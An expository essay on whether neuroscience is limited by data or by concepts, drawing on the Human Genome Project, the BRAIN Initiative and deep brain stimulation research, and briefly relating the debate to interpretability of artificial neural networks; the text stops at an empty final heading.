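# Data or concepts: the debate over what limits progress in neuroscience, and what it implies for interpretability research

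## What it means for a science to be short of data or short of concepts

Neuroscientists disagree about what limits progress in their field. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which tests the field's methods on a computer chip, describes a "popular belief" among neuroscientists that neuroscience is "primarily data limited", and that larger and richer datasets, analyzed with good algorithms, will lead to fundamental insight. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* (Roland, 2023) argues that most of the obstacles are conceptual, rather than a lack of data or methods.

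### Neurons, and three ways to study them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, mostly on a tree of fine branches (its dendrites), and sends signals out along a fiber (its axon). Most neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that run down the axon to its tips. At contact points called synapses, each pulse can release a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire a spike. According to Roland, one axon can have a thousand branches, so a single spike at its root becomes about five hundred at its tips.

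A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out a function, such as holding the eyes steady while the head turns. A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons in a brain or part of a brain.

Neuroscientists do three basic kinds of experiment. They map structure, for instance by photographing very thin slices of tissue under an electron microscope and tracing each cell from one slice to the next. They record activity, with fine electrodes that pick up spikes or with proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They also intervene, by removing, silencing or stimulating a part of the brain and looking for what else changes. A map shows which neurons could affect which, and a recording shows which ones were active and when. But two neurons can be active together without either affecting the other, so researchers usually have to intervene to find out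 what depends on what.

### Four shortages

A field is data-limited if more or better measurements would bring understanding, given the ideas and analysis methods it already has. It is concept-limited if it lacks the ideas needed to interpret its measurements, so more of the same data would not help. These two labels cover at least four different complaints, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how a small fish keeps itself upright in moving water.

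The laboratory may have too few measurements. It suspects that certain neurons fire faster the further the fish rolls to the left, but it has recorded only six of them, in one animal, for ten minutes, and the counts are too noisy to tell. More recordings of the same kind would solve this problem. To check whether it is short of data, the laboratory can run its existing analysis on half the data and then on all of it. If the answer improves, that is a sign that it needs more. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) ran a check of this kind on the visual cortex of mice, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. They fitted models to between 4 and 76 minutes of recording from each of four mice and tested them all on recordings they had held back. They concluded that the larger dataset was the main reason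 their predictions improved.

Suppose the laboratory has a perfect map of every connection in the fish and in fifty of its siblings. If the map leaves out how strongly each connection acts, two models can fit it equally well even though one keeps the fish upright and the other lets it capsize. A few recordings might distinguish the models, but another map would not. The laboratory has the wrong kind of measurement, and it can recognize this because the rival models make the same predictions about everything it measures and differ on something it could measure but doesn't. Beiran, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reproduced the difficulty in simulation. A "student" network had the same wiring as a "teacher" network but different properties in its individual neurons and synapses, and the shared wiring was often too little to determine the activity.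 Recordings of spikes can also miss relevant activity. Roland points out that up to 40 percent of neurons may not fire during an experiment, and that these cells could still take part through voltage changes in their dendrites.

A science can also be limited by weak analysis. Suppose a laboratory has recorded every relevant neuron for hours, and the recordings contain enough information to answer its question. Two neurons keep firing together, but the laboratory's software cannot tell whether one drives the other or a third drives both. The laboratory can test the software on a simulated circuit, where it chose the wiring and so knows the correct answer. If the software gets the wiring wrong however much data it has, while another method gets it right from the same data, the bottleneck was the method.

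Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, provide a real example of a new equation for data that laboratories already collect, the times of neurons' spikes. One neuron can affect another directly or through a chain of other neurons. Wakhloo and Mizera write the sum of all these routes as I + V + V² + V³ + …, where I stands for each neuron's own activity, V is the table of direct effects, V² covers every two-step route, and so on. Short routes leave fast peaks in the correlation between two neurons' spikes, and longer routes leave slower ones. The high-frequency part of the correlation therefore mostly reflects the direct connections, and one can solve for them without observing the whole network. From 5.6 hours of simulated recording of 200 neurons in a network of 1,000, they reconstructed direct effects and compared them with the true ones. The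 equation assumes that the network is in a steady state, without large collective swings of activity, which may not be true of a brain in the middle of a task.

Finally, the laboratory might have every connection, every spike and excellent software, but nobody who has heard of feedback. Its data show neurons whose firing seems both to cause the fish's roll and to result from it, and recording more of the same doesn't explain why. Then somebody proposes that the circuit detects the tilt and acts to cancel it. This explains the existing data and leads to a prediction that nobody would have thought to test, which is that the fish should start to rock from side to side if the signal is delayed enough.

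A field that doubles its data and understands no more than before has not thereby shown that it lacks concepts. The wrong kind of measurement would produce the same disappointment, and so would weak analysis. The tests are lopsided as well. A laboratory can plot its learning curve before it buys the next microscope, but it cannot test for an idea it doesn't have. A missing concept shows itself by elimination, or in hindsight, once somebody has supplied it. (This makes "we lack concepts" an easy thing to say and a hard thing to refute.)

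Roland argues that neuroscientists borrow many of their concepts from other disciplines and then bend the data to fit. For example, raw recordings seldom oscillate, so researchers filter the irregular signal down to a narrow band, which produces an oscillation. Roland also observes that detailed models of the cortex become inactive once their input stops, whereas living brains stay active awake or asleep. The filtering example is a fair criticism of how neuroscientists use the concept of oscillation. The inactive models are weaker evidence of a missing concept, because unmeasured properties of the cells could explain the inactivity just as well.

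### What would count as understanding

Some of the disagreement is about the goal. By the most permissive standard, scientists understand a system if they can predict what it will do. Hopes for large datasets depend heavily on this standard. *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*, an essay in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, calls for very large models and vast shared archives of neural data, on the grounds that general methods at large scale have outperformed specialized ones in AI.

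To model the mouse visual cortex, Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice and trained the core of their model on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from eight of them. With that core, they needed less than half an hour of recordings from a new mouse to reach an accuracy that took models trained from scratch more than an hour of recordings. Although trained only on natural video, the model also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing spots and drifting striped patches. Serre and Pavlick (2025) accept these results in *From Prediction to Understanding*, but write that the model's internal weights partly match the anatomy without revealing the circuit mechanisms by which the cortex computes. The results therefore show that research on the mouse visual cortex was short of data for predicting responses and that more data helped, but they don't show that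 a shortage of data is what limits understanding of the mechanism.

Another standard is control, the ability to change a system on purpose and get the intended result. A closely related standard is repair, which *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) made into a well-known test. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Researchers in the field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year and, as an older colleague had warned, seemed to understand less as they gathered more facts. To see whether the fault lay in how biologists work, Lazebnik imagined them applying their methods to a broken transistor radio, a device with about a hundred parts that engineers understand completely.

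The imagined biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios and open them up. They sort the parts by shape and color, then remove them one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and examine the ones that fail. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music, and the long metal object it leads to is named the Most Important Component. A rival finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and a third researcher finds the switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. Presumably the two objects are the aerials of a portable radio, and the switch is its waveband switch. The biologists end up with a catalog of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

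Lazebnik's biologists can fix the radio if a single part has burnt out, because they can identify the part by its black color and smell, then replace it. If several adjustable parts are out of tune, Lazebnik thinks they have almost no chance, because mistuning shows neither in a part's appearance nor in its connections. A trained repairman could fix it. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the value of each part, so anyone with the training can calculate from it, whereas a biologist's diagram of arrows is usually useless for calculation.

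Repair is therefore a loose standard, since replacing a burnt part takes a good catalog, while retuning takes something more like a theory. The story also shows how a missing concept can look like a missing measurement. The biologists failed to measure the parts' electrical values only because nothing in their way of describing a radio made those values seem worth measuring. But the parable favors Lazebnik's conclusion, because people designed the radio using circuit theory, so the right language already existed, whereas nobody designed the cell. Lazebnik replies that an approach too weak for a simple system will hardly do better on a complex one. That is a reason to doubt the old approach, but it doesn't show that a better language for cells exists. Lazebnik also admits in a caption that the actual radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram was missing, so concepts alone were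 not enough to fix it.

Jonas and Kording describe a related test, replacement, under which one understands a part of the brain when one can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic device could take its place. But an artificial network could learn to do the part's job without anyone knowing how it does so. Serre and Pavlick give a similar warning about replacing one black box with another. Alongside the replacement test, Jonas and Kording present the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from its procedure and its physical parts.

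The most demanding standard is explanation in terms that carry over to new cases. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the spike as an example. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described it with four variables. Sodium flows quickly into the cell, potassium flows slowly out, and the interplay makes the pulse. Their equations predict the spike's shape and explain why it has that shape. The essay also uses an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues to show that a model can predict accurately without providing such an explanation. They trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they tuned it further to infer the force of gravity, it produced a different law for each subset of the data. The essay concedes that if accurate predictions lead to drugs that work, the public may not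 miss the explanation. But it argues that a law also applies to situations the data don't cover, and that nobody could send a rocket to the moon without one.

Deep brain stimulation shows that doctors can control symptoms of Parkinson's disease without fully understanding how the treatment works. Surgeons implant an electrode, often in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps regulate movement, and the electrode delivers about 130 pulses a second. US regulators approved the treatment for tremor in 1997 and for advanced Parkinson's in 2002, and it is now standard for patients whom drugs no longer help. Yet Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear dynamics and multiscale mechanisms of deep brain stimulation*, call its mechanisms "incompletely understood". The early theory was that the pulses silence an overactive nucleus, since destroying the nucleus also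 relieves symptoms. Later experiments found that stimulation can quiet the cell bodies near the electrode while activating their axons, and can raise activity in downstream areas where silencing the nucleus should not raise it.

Researchers disagree even about whether explaining deep brain stimulation requires more data or new concepts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism with better measurements in *Differential synaptic depression mediates the therapeutic effect of deep brain stimulation*. Using fluorescent sensors in mice, they found that the pulses excite the incoming axons but reduce the chemical signals those axons release. The excitatory signal falls more than the inhibitory one, so the neurons of the stimulated nucleus become less active. When the researchers silenced those neurons by other means, the mice improved in much the same way. Yuan and colleagues, reviewing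 the field a few months later, say that several mechanisms already have experimental support and that the difficulty is describing how they interact as the state of the brain changes. They propose using concepts from the mathematics of nonlinear dynamics to do this. The mouse study has the stronger support so far because Li, Zhou and colleagues named a mechanism and tested it by intervening, though a result in mice may not cover everything that stimulation does in patients.

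Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what an artificial neural network does through its internal parts and their interactions. The dispute interests them because they can measure every internal quantity of the network and alter any part of it. If neuroscience lacks data, these researchers should be able to get much further than neuroscientists have, but if it lacks concepts, they could run into the same trouble even with perfect measurements.

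## The Human Genome Project as the model for large-scale neuroscience

The Human Genome Project was an international effort from 1990 to 2003 to sequence the human genome, the full set of human DNA. DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, written as A, C, G and T, and sequencing it means working out their order. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion of these letters. Some stretches, called genes, carry the instructions for making proteins and other working molecules. Advocates of large brain projects have used the genome project as their main precedent because it changed biology by collecting data on an industrial scale.

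### What the project set out to do

In 1988, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences drew up the original goals of the Human Genome Project, which included sequencing the human genome and the genomes of several simpler organisms. Planners told the US Congress that the work would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), reports that the project finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion. That sum also paid for new technology, the genomes of other organisms and research on ethics. NHGRI later estimated that the first human sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

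The project defined "finished" precisely. The sequence had to contain fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, with gaps only where existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. The 2003 version covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes and had fewer than 400 gaps. According to NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*, the project covered 92 percent of the whole genome, and another consortium filled in the rest in 2022. The fact sheet also calls the project "discovery-driven", meaning researchers explored unknown territory without first forming a hypothesis.

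The Human Genome Project released its data almost as fast as it produced them. A 1991 policy had allowed laboratories to wait six months before releasing data. In February 1996, at a meeting in Bermuda, the funders and the sequencing centers agreed that human sequence should be in the public domain. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* records that some centers would automatically release every assembled piece longer than 1,000 letters each day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily sharing to biologists who worked on the worm *C. elegans*.

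### George Church's answer to the critics

In 2011, 25 researchers met at Chicheley Hall in England to discuss how neuroscience and nanoscience could help each other. In the last session, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste proposed developing technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. According to *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (Yuste, 2017), several people objected that this was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce more data than researchers could handle. George Church, a pioneer of the Human Genome Project, was visibly upset. He replied that critics had made exactly these objections to the genome project, and that it had finished early and revolutionized biology and medicine. That evening Yuste, Church and three others drafted the Brain Activity Map, a proposal for a project on the scale of the genome project.

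Church had a good answer to the first two objections. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the 1988 committee, recalled in NHGRI's announcement that the committee had not been sure 99.9 percent accuracy was possible. The finished sequence reached 99.99 percent. The worry about drowning in data is different, because it concerns what researchers would do with the recordings once they had them. The genome project's success answers that worry only if brain recordings share the properties that made DNA sequences useful.

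Supporters of the Human Brain Project, a European program built around computer simulation, also pointed out that biologists had at first criticized the genome project. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, replied that the genome project's goals were "well defined" and that its challenges were mostly technological and "well posed". They thought neither was true of the Human Brain Project. The year before, Practical Neurology's *The Brain Activity Map* had reported a similar criticism of the American proposal, that its conceptual goals were less well defined than the genome project's. The article added that the technology to sequence the genome had already existed, while the technology to record a whole human brain did not. This is only partly right, because the genome project had to improve the existing sequencing method greatly.

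### Testing the analogy

A genome is finite, so anyone can check how much of it remains unread. A wiring diagram of one particular brain has a similar endpoint, because it is complete when it includes every neuron and every synapse. Brain activity has no such endpoint. A laboratory that could record every neuron in an animal would still have to decide how long to record and what the animal should be doing. In 2013, Misha Ahrens and Philipp Keller recorded more than 80 percent of the neurons in the brain of a larval zebrafish, but they took 0.8 images a second, far too few to separate individual spikes, and they captured only what that brain was doing at the time.

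Sequencing also produces only one kind of data. A stretch of DNA read in Japan and another read in Britain are both strings of the same four letters, so a computer can join them where they overlap. The genome project could even combine DNA from different people, because any two human genomes are nearly identical. About 70 percent of its reference sequence came from one donor and the rest from 19 others. Nobody could combine recordings from 20 people into a single recording of the human cortex, because most neurons in one person's cortex have no exact counterpart in another's. Recordings also differ with the instrument and the task, and Frégnac and Laurent complained that neuroscience had no unified format for labeling data collected under different conditions. Wiring data are more uniform, because they consist of cells and the contacts between them, but they too describe individual brains.

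The most important difference is that geneticists already had a rule for reading genes. Under the genetic code, each group of three letters in a gene, called a codon, stands for one building block of a protein or for the end of the protein. Yuste recounts how Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and Leslie Barnett found that the groups have three letters by using a chemical that deletes single letters from the DNA of a virus. One or two deletions shift all the later groups out of step and ruin the protein, but a third brings them back into step, and the virus works again. Biologists worked out the rest of the code during the 1960s, more than twenty years before the genome project began, so a computer could translate a gene once somebody had located it.

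Neuroscientists have no comparable rule for brain activity or wiring. Yuste suggests that groups of neurons firing together "could represent" the codons of a neural code, but writes that the field is "not there yet" and that the question of a neural code may be "ill-posed". In genetics, a small experiment supplied the concept and mass sequencing came later. The Brain Activity Map reversed this order, in the hope that large recordings would reveal the code. They may still do so, but the genome project is not a precedent for finding a code this way.

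Sequencing then became much cheaper. By NHGRI's estimates, a second human genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003, and a good draft cost less than $1,500 by late 2015. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the institute's price series, gives a price of about $500 for 2022. The steepest fall began in 2008, when sequencing centers switched to a new generation of machines. Low prices made possible *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (2025), which would have cost about $25 trillion at the 2003 price. Wiring diagrams could become cheaper in a similar way, because their price can reasonably be measured per cubic millimeter of traced tissue. The price of recording a neuron can fall too, but the benefit is less clear, because an hour of recording during sleep can't replace an hour during a hunt. NHGRI's price series also leaves out the cost of interpreting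 the results, and neuroscientists who complain of missing concepts expect interpretation to be the difficult part.

Small laboratories benefited from the genome almost at once. A group looking for the cause of an inherited disease could consult a free database instead of sequencing the region itself. Researchers knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003. A wiring diagram can help small laboratories similarly, since a researcher who studies one neuron can look up its partners. Recordings are harder to reuse for a different question, though there is some carry-over. Wang and colleagues found that their model of the mouse visual cortex needed less recording from each new animal.

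### What the sequence explained

The genome project is also a test of how much understanding a complete dataset brings. Its first big surprise was how few genes there were. The project's first five-year plan set out to find "the location of the estimated 100,000 human genes" (quoted in Salzberg, 2018, *Open questions*). The two papers that published the genome in 2001 reported 31,000 and 26,588 protein-coding genes, and by 2004 the estimate was 24,000. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, merged the three main catalogs and counted 21,871. Of these, 19,268 are classified as coding in all three catalogs, and as many as 3,000 of the total may not be protein-coding genes.

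Here biologists needed only data, not a new concept, to correct a belief that was wrong by a factor of about five. The remaining disagreement is partly about how to define "gene". Cells copy genes into RNA, a close relative of DNA, and some RNA molecules do a job without being translated into protein. Salzberg counts the DNA these molecules are copied from as genes if the RNA is "functional", and admits that this raises the question of what "functional" means.

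Geneticists have argued over that question for more than a decade. Protein-coding sequence makes up only about 1.5 percent of the genome, so the genetic code does not help interpret most of what the project read. A follow-up project, ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), measured biochemical activity across the genome, such as which stretches cells copy into RNA. In 2012 its researchers assigned a "biochemical function" to 80 percent of the genome. Critics soon objected that this definition of function was extremely loose, according to *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014).

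*An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) explains that the objection rests on the difference between what a piece of DNA does and why it exists, meaning which of its effects natural selection has favored. If any effect counts as a function, a pedestrian hit by a car has the function of denting the hood. On the other side, *The extent of functionality in the human genome* (2013) argues that critics infer a lack of function because about 90 percent of the genome shows little sign of conservation during evolution, and that this inference depends on a questionable assumption about which sequences were useless to begin with.

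More measurements of biochemical activity would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what such activity shows. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) combined 22 kinds of evidence and classed 33.3 percent of the genome as functional, while noting that estimates by other methods "differed drastically". *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) still presents the two positions as opposed. The dispute is a fair example of a concept-limited question, although data matter again once a biologist chooses a definition. Under the evolutionary definition, for example, the biologist can look for signs that selection has preserved a stretch of DNA.

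Researchers also hoped that the sequence would help explain why people differ, especially in their risk of common diseases. Their main tool has been the genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of many people to find variants associated with a trait. These studies have found a large number of variants with very small effects. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022) used data from 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 variants, in segments that cover about 21 percent of the genome. Together these variants account for 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20 percent in other populations.

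For years, the genetic variants that researchers could measure explained much less of the differences between people than family studies predicted. Geneticists called this gap "missing heritability", where heritability is the share of those differences that genetic differences account for. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, closed most of the gap with more data. They analyzed the whole genomes of 347,630 people and found that, on average across 34 traits, the measured variants captured about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a commentary on this study and two others, notes that three different methods now put average heritability at about 30 percent. Progress on missing heritability had therefore been limited mainly by a lack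 of data.

Geneticists can know that the variants jointly account for a trait and still know little about how they produce it. In the same study, an association with a common variant explained on average 0.023 percent of the variation in a trait, and about 83 percent of the heritability captured by sequencing lay outside protein-coding DNA. Wainschtein and colleagues write that the nature of most causal variants remains largely unknown. Larger samples may also keep identifying the same regions of the genome. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) attributed all the height heritability it found in rarer variants to DNA within 35,000 letters of already known common variants. These results greatly help geneticists who want to predict height, but those who want to know how a particular variant makes people taller will usually have to alter it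 in cells or animals and see what changes.

The genome project supports the idea that a large, well-organized effort can produce a reference that thousands of laboratories use, and that experts can be too pessimistic about technology. It is a fairly good model for producing a wiring diagram of the brain, although nobody has the equivalent of a genetic code for reading one. It is a much weaker model for recording neural activity, which is what Church was defending at Chicheley Hall.

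## The BRAIN Initiative and the case for building tools first

President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in 2013. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, leads the research program. Its plan is to fund better ways to map, record and alter neural circuits, in the expectation that discoveries will follow. This is a tools-first strategy, in which funders invest in new techniques ahead of specific hypotheses. The initiative grew out of the Brain Activity Map, the proposal that Yuste, Church and three others drafted at Chicheley Hall.

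### The argument from emergence

In *Neural Circuit Mapping Project* (2012), Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues also planned to use the recorded spikes to work out a circuit's wiring. *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (2012), the journal version, argues for recording every neuron because a circuit's function is an emergent property, one that arises from the coordinated activity of large numbers of neurons.

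Yuste and Church (2014), in *The New Century of the Brain*, explained the idea with an analogy to carbon. Carbon atoms form hard diamond or soft graphite depending on how they bond, so examining one atom would not reveal the difference. Recording one neuron, they wrote, is like trying to follow a film by watching a single pixel. Instruments that cover the whole brain are too coarse to show individual neurons. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of more than 100,000 cells, and each element of a functional MRI scan covers about 80,000 neurons and registers changes in blood flow instead of spikes. Yuste and Church expected to find perceptions and memories in chains of hundreds or thousands of neurons, an intermediate scale that nobody had the tools to record.

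The Brain Activity Map started from an existing concept, that groups of neurons are the unit of function. Yuste traces it to the 1930s, when Rafael Lorente de Nó suggested that loops of neurons keep activity going after a stimulus has ended. John Hopfield gave the idea a mathematical form in 1982. In his model, neurons that feed back onto one another settle into stable patterns, called attractors, each of which can store a memory. Given part of a pattern, the network fills in the rest. Over lunches with Hopfield and others at Bell Labs in the 1990s, Yuste argued for the older view, that the individual neuron is the unit of function, but changed his mind. Researchers still had to find out whether real brains contain such groups of neurons and whether the groups do anything. The Brain Activity Map therefore rested on the claim that neuroscience was data-limited in the strict sense, meaning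 that it had an idea but no way to test it.

By March 2013, the proposers had set targets of monitoring or controlling tens of thousands of neurons within five years, at least ten times as many within ten years, and a million within fifteen. A million would be enough to cover the entire brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex.

### Objections to recording every spike

A neuroscientist who was mapping the circuits of the mouse brain called the goal conceptually incoherent in *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*, an essay in Scientific American. Spikes depend on what happens outside the brain as well as inside it, so to make sense of a complete recording, a laboratory would also need a record of everything the animal sensed and did. It would need the same for many animals, since no two have the same brain or history, and the measuring would never end. The laboratory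 could instead record fewer neurons and control the surroundings, but neuroscientists were already doing that.

The author also doubted that such a recording would contain what scientists want. A tape recorder can replay every English sentence a person has spoken, but nobody would say it knows English. Scientists want the laws that govern what a brain could do in any circumstances, and the author thought the connections between neurons and the physiology of single cells determine those laws. Someone who knew both could in principle calculate every spike. This is more an argument for different data than against data. The cell measurements would also have to be very accurate, because in Beiran's simulations networks with identical wiring often behaved differently when their cells differed.

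A further objection is that emergence does not by itself mean every neuron must be recorded. Physicists worked out the laws of heat before they understood how molecules move, and they later connected the two using statistics rather than the path of each molecule. Yuste and Church themselves gave temperature as an example of an emergent property, yet a thermometer measures it without tracking individual molecules. If circuit function arises from many neurons together, researchers need to find the right summary of their activity, which may or may not require recording all of them. For the brain, the essay suggests starting from behavior, from psychological notions such as memory and attention, and from what an animal must be able to do to survive.

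The objection succeeds against the slogan "every spike from every neuron", but it is weaker against the case for larger recordings. People could feel heat long before they had a theory of it, whereas nobody knows which summaries of neural activity to look for, and a large recording is one place to search for them.

### How many neurons researchers can now record

The field has beaten the proposal's targets for the number of neurons recorded. In 2021, Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University imaged about a million neurons in the cortex of a mouse, seven years ahead of schedule. But the proposal's goal was millisecond precision, and the microscope took only about two images a second when imaging that many neurons. The laboratory also relied on calcium imaging, in which a neuron glows when calcium enters it after a spike. Yuste, who pioneered the method, and Church had warned that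 it is too slow to follow rapid firing and cannot detect the signals that inhibit a cell.

Electrodes can time each spike. Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that became common after 2017, read from several hundred points at once. Laboratories that insert several of them usually record spikes from a few thousand neurons at most, which is still hundreds of times fewer than a million.

### What *BRAIN 2025* changed

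After Obama's announcement, NIH asked a group of neuroscientists chaired by Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome to turn the idea into a plan, published as *BRAIN 2025* (2014). The plan aimed to record 10,000 to 100,000 neurons in a behaving mammal within five years and one to ten million within ten, which was more ambitious than the Brain Activity Map's targets. But it dropped the aim of recording every neuron in every circuit. It kept complete recording only as a test case in small transparent animals such as worms and fly larvae, and left open whether this would let researchers understand an animal's full range of behavior. In larger brains, if a few shared patterns account for most of the activity, choosing the right neurons would matter more than recording them all.

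The plan lists seven priorities:

1. Take a census of the brain's cell types, and find ways to reach each type in experiments.
2. Map connections at every scale, from single synapses to the whole brain.
3. Record the activity of many more neurons.
4. Develop precise ways to intervene in circuits.
5. Develop theory and methods of data analysis.
6. Study the human brain directly, for instance in patients who have implanted electrodes.
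7. Combine all of these in the same experiments.

The first two priorities supply much of what the critic in Scientific American had found missing. The plan also calls behavior "an indispensable anchor" for neuroscience, because it defines what the field is trying to explain.

The argument for starting with tools is that progress in any field is, according to NIH, "limited to a large extent by the experiments that are technically possible". *The BRAIN Initiative* (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues, 2015), a summary by members of the same group, gives the historical example of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, whose work with the microscope laid the foundation for the doctrine that the brain consists of separate cells.

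Some advances have also come from applying an idea from another field, without a new instrument, and the plan's own list of theoretical successes includes one. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded neurons that release dopamine in monkeys, using electrodes of a kind that had existed for decades. The neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light announced the juice, they fired in response to the light instead, and if the juice then failed to come, they briefly stopped firing. Theorists recognized this pattern as a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, which computer scientists were already using to train programs.

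The next premise is that the gap in knowledge lies at a particular scale. Jorgenson and colleagues write that neuroscientists could study single cells in fine detail or large areas coarsely, but not the thousands or millions of neurons that make up a working circuit. This was accurate in 2014, when fast recordings typically covered tens to hundreds of neurons. The unmeasured scale might not be where the explanation lies, but nobody could rule it out without measuring it.

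The argument also depends on who makes discoveries. Jorgenson and colleagues expected them to come from small groups in hundreds of laboratories rather than a central planning committee, so they tried to name problems and promising approaches without dictating answers. The best reason for building tools first is that when nobody knows which theory is right, funding a microscope that can test many of them is safer than funding a huge experiment designed around one. But tools also limit what laboratories can study. NIH concedes that large-scale recording often restricts what an animal can do, because the equipment holds its head still or tethers it. If many laboratories buy the same microscope, they may all end up studying animals under the same restrictions.

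### Theory in the plan

The fifth priority describes four roles for theory. Models organize what researchers already know and predict what an experiment should find. Confirmatory statistics test a stated hypothesis. Exploratory methods search a large dataset for regularities before anyone has a hypothesis, though NIH adds that genuine understanding will typically require a proper test afterward. Researchers use formal theory to find principles that unify many experiments, which might explain, for instance, how a brain computes reliably when its billions of parts are noisy and keep readjusting.

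The working group wanted theorists to help design experiments, not just interpret them afterward. It warned that even excellent data may not settle much if collected without a theory. A theorist can estimate how many neurons and repetitions an experiment needs and judge whether the animal's task is complex enough.

The plan's discussion of dimensions shows why the animal's task matters. If a hundred neurons always rise and fall together, a single number describes them all, and their activity has one dimension. In recordings of tens to hundreds of neurons, activity usually has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The brain may work with only a few variables, in which case a modest sample of neurons would reveal most of what matters. But the number of dimensions may also be low because the task was too simple or the recording too short. A mouse that only chooses between left and right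 has little need for more complex neural activity. Recording more neurons during the same task would not distinguish these explanations, so NIH called for richer behavior and more varied stimuli along with larger recordings.

The plan admits that neuroscience lacks concepts as well as data. It states that the field has no systematic theory of how the activity of neurons encodes information, and that a brain-based theory of language and other symbolic abilities is "notably lacking". To attract theorists, it recommends grants that pair them with experimenters, incentives for departments to hire theorists, and better mathematical training for students.

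The plan is tools-first because its timetable gives the first five years mainly to technology and the next five mainly to discovery. The goals for the first five years also include systematic theories of how neurons encode information, listed in much the same format as the new microscopes and electrodes. An engineer can commit with some confidence to building a denser electrode by a certain date, but nobody knows how to make that commitment for a theory of neural coding.

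In the Simons Foundation's *Capturing the Whole Brain in Action* (2016), Andrew Leifer, who records activity across whole brains, said that neuroscientists had good general principles for single neurons but no universal principles for how collections of neurons work together.

### Combining the tools

NIH says the seventh priority best captures the initiative's purpose. Researchers would record from neurons of a known type, alter their activity to see what depends on it, trace their connections in the same tissue and build a model of the result. They would combine these methods because recordings alone usually fit more than one mechanism. In the terms used earlier, a laboratory that only records may have the wrong kind of measurement, however many neurons it records from.

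The plan gives an example from eye movement. After the eyes move to a new position, certain neurons in the brainstem keep firing steadily, which holds the eyes there. Researchers had long suspected that these neurons keep firing because they excite one another. The plan proposed recording the neurons, then tracing their wiring to see whether these feedback connections exist.

In 2024, Ashwin Vishwanathan, Sebastian Seung and colleagues reported a study close to this in larval zebrafish. They reconstructed the wiring of part of the brainstem and found loops of connected neurons, of the kind the feedback theory requires, among the cells that control the eyes. They then built a model directly from the wiring, and its predictions of how neurons there represent eye position agreed statistically with recordings. This strongly supports the tools-first strategy, in a case where researchers already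 knew from the theory what to look for.

### Money

NIH's first awards under the initiative totaled $46 million in fiscal 2014, according to Jorgenson and colleagues. The plan proposed about $4.5 billion over 12 years, with annual spending rising to $400 million by 2020 and then to about $500 million. The working group called these figures provisional because it had not done a detailed cost analysis. The figures also exclude the cost of bringing devices to patients, which the group estimated at $100 million to $200 million for a single new stimulating or recording device.

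The initiative's annual budget peaked at $680 million in fiscal 2023 and fell to $321 million by fiscal 2025. Most of the drop came from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which provided the initiative with about $1.5 billion over ten years in unequal installments. The installment was $450 million in 2023 and $91 million in 2025. The final installment, in 2026, was $195 million, and from fiscal 2027 the initiative depends on ordinary annual appropriations.

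The fall in funding is therefore weak evidence about whether the strategy worked, because Congress set the schedule years before most of the tools existed. But it does make the strategy harder to judge. The working group had reserved the plan's later years for combining the tools and using them to answer questions, and had argued that steady support would draw talented scientists into long collaborations. If fewer discoveries appear than the group hoped, the cause could be a mistaken strategy or an unsteady budget.

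### The record so far

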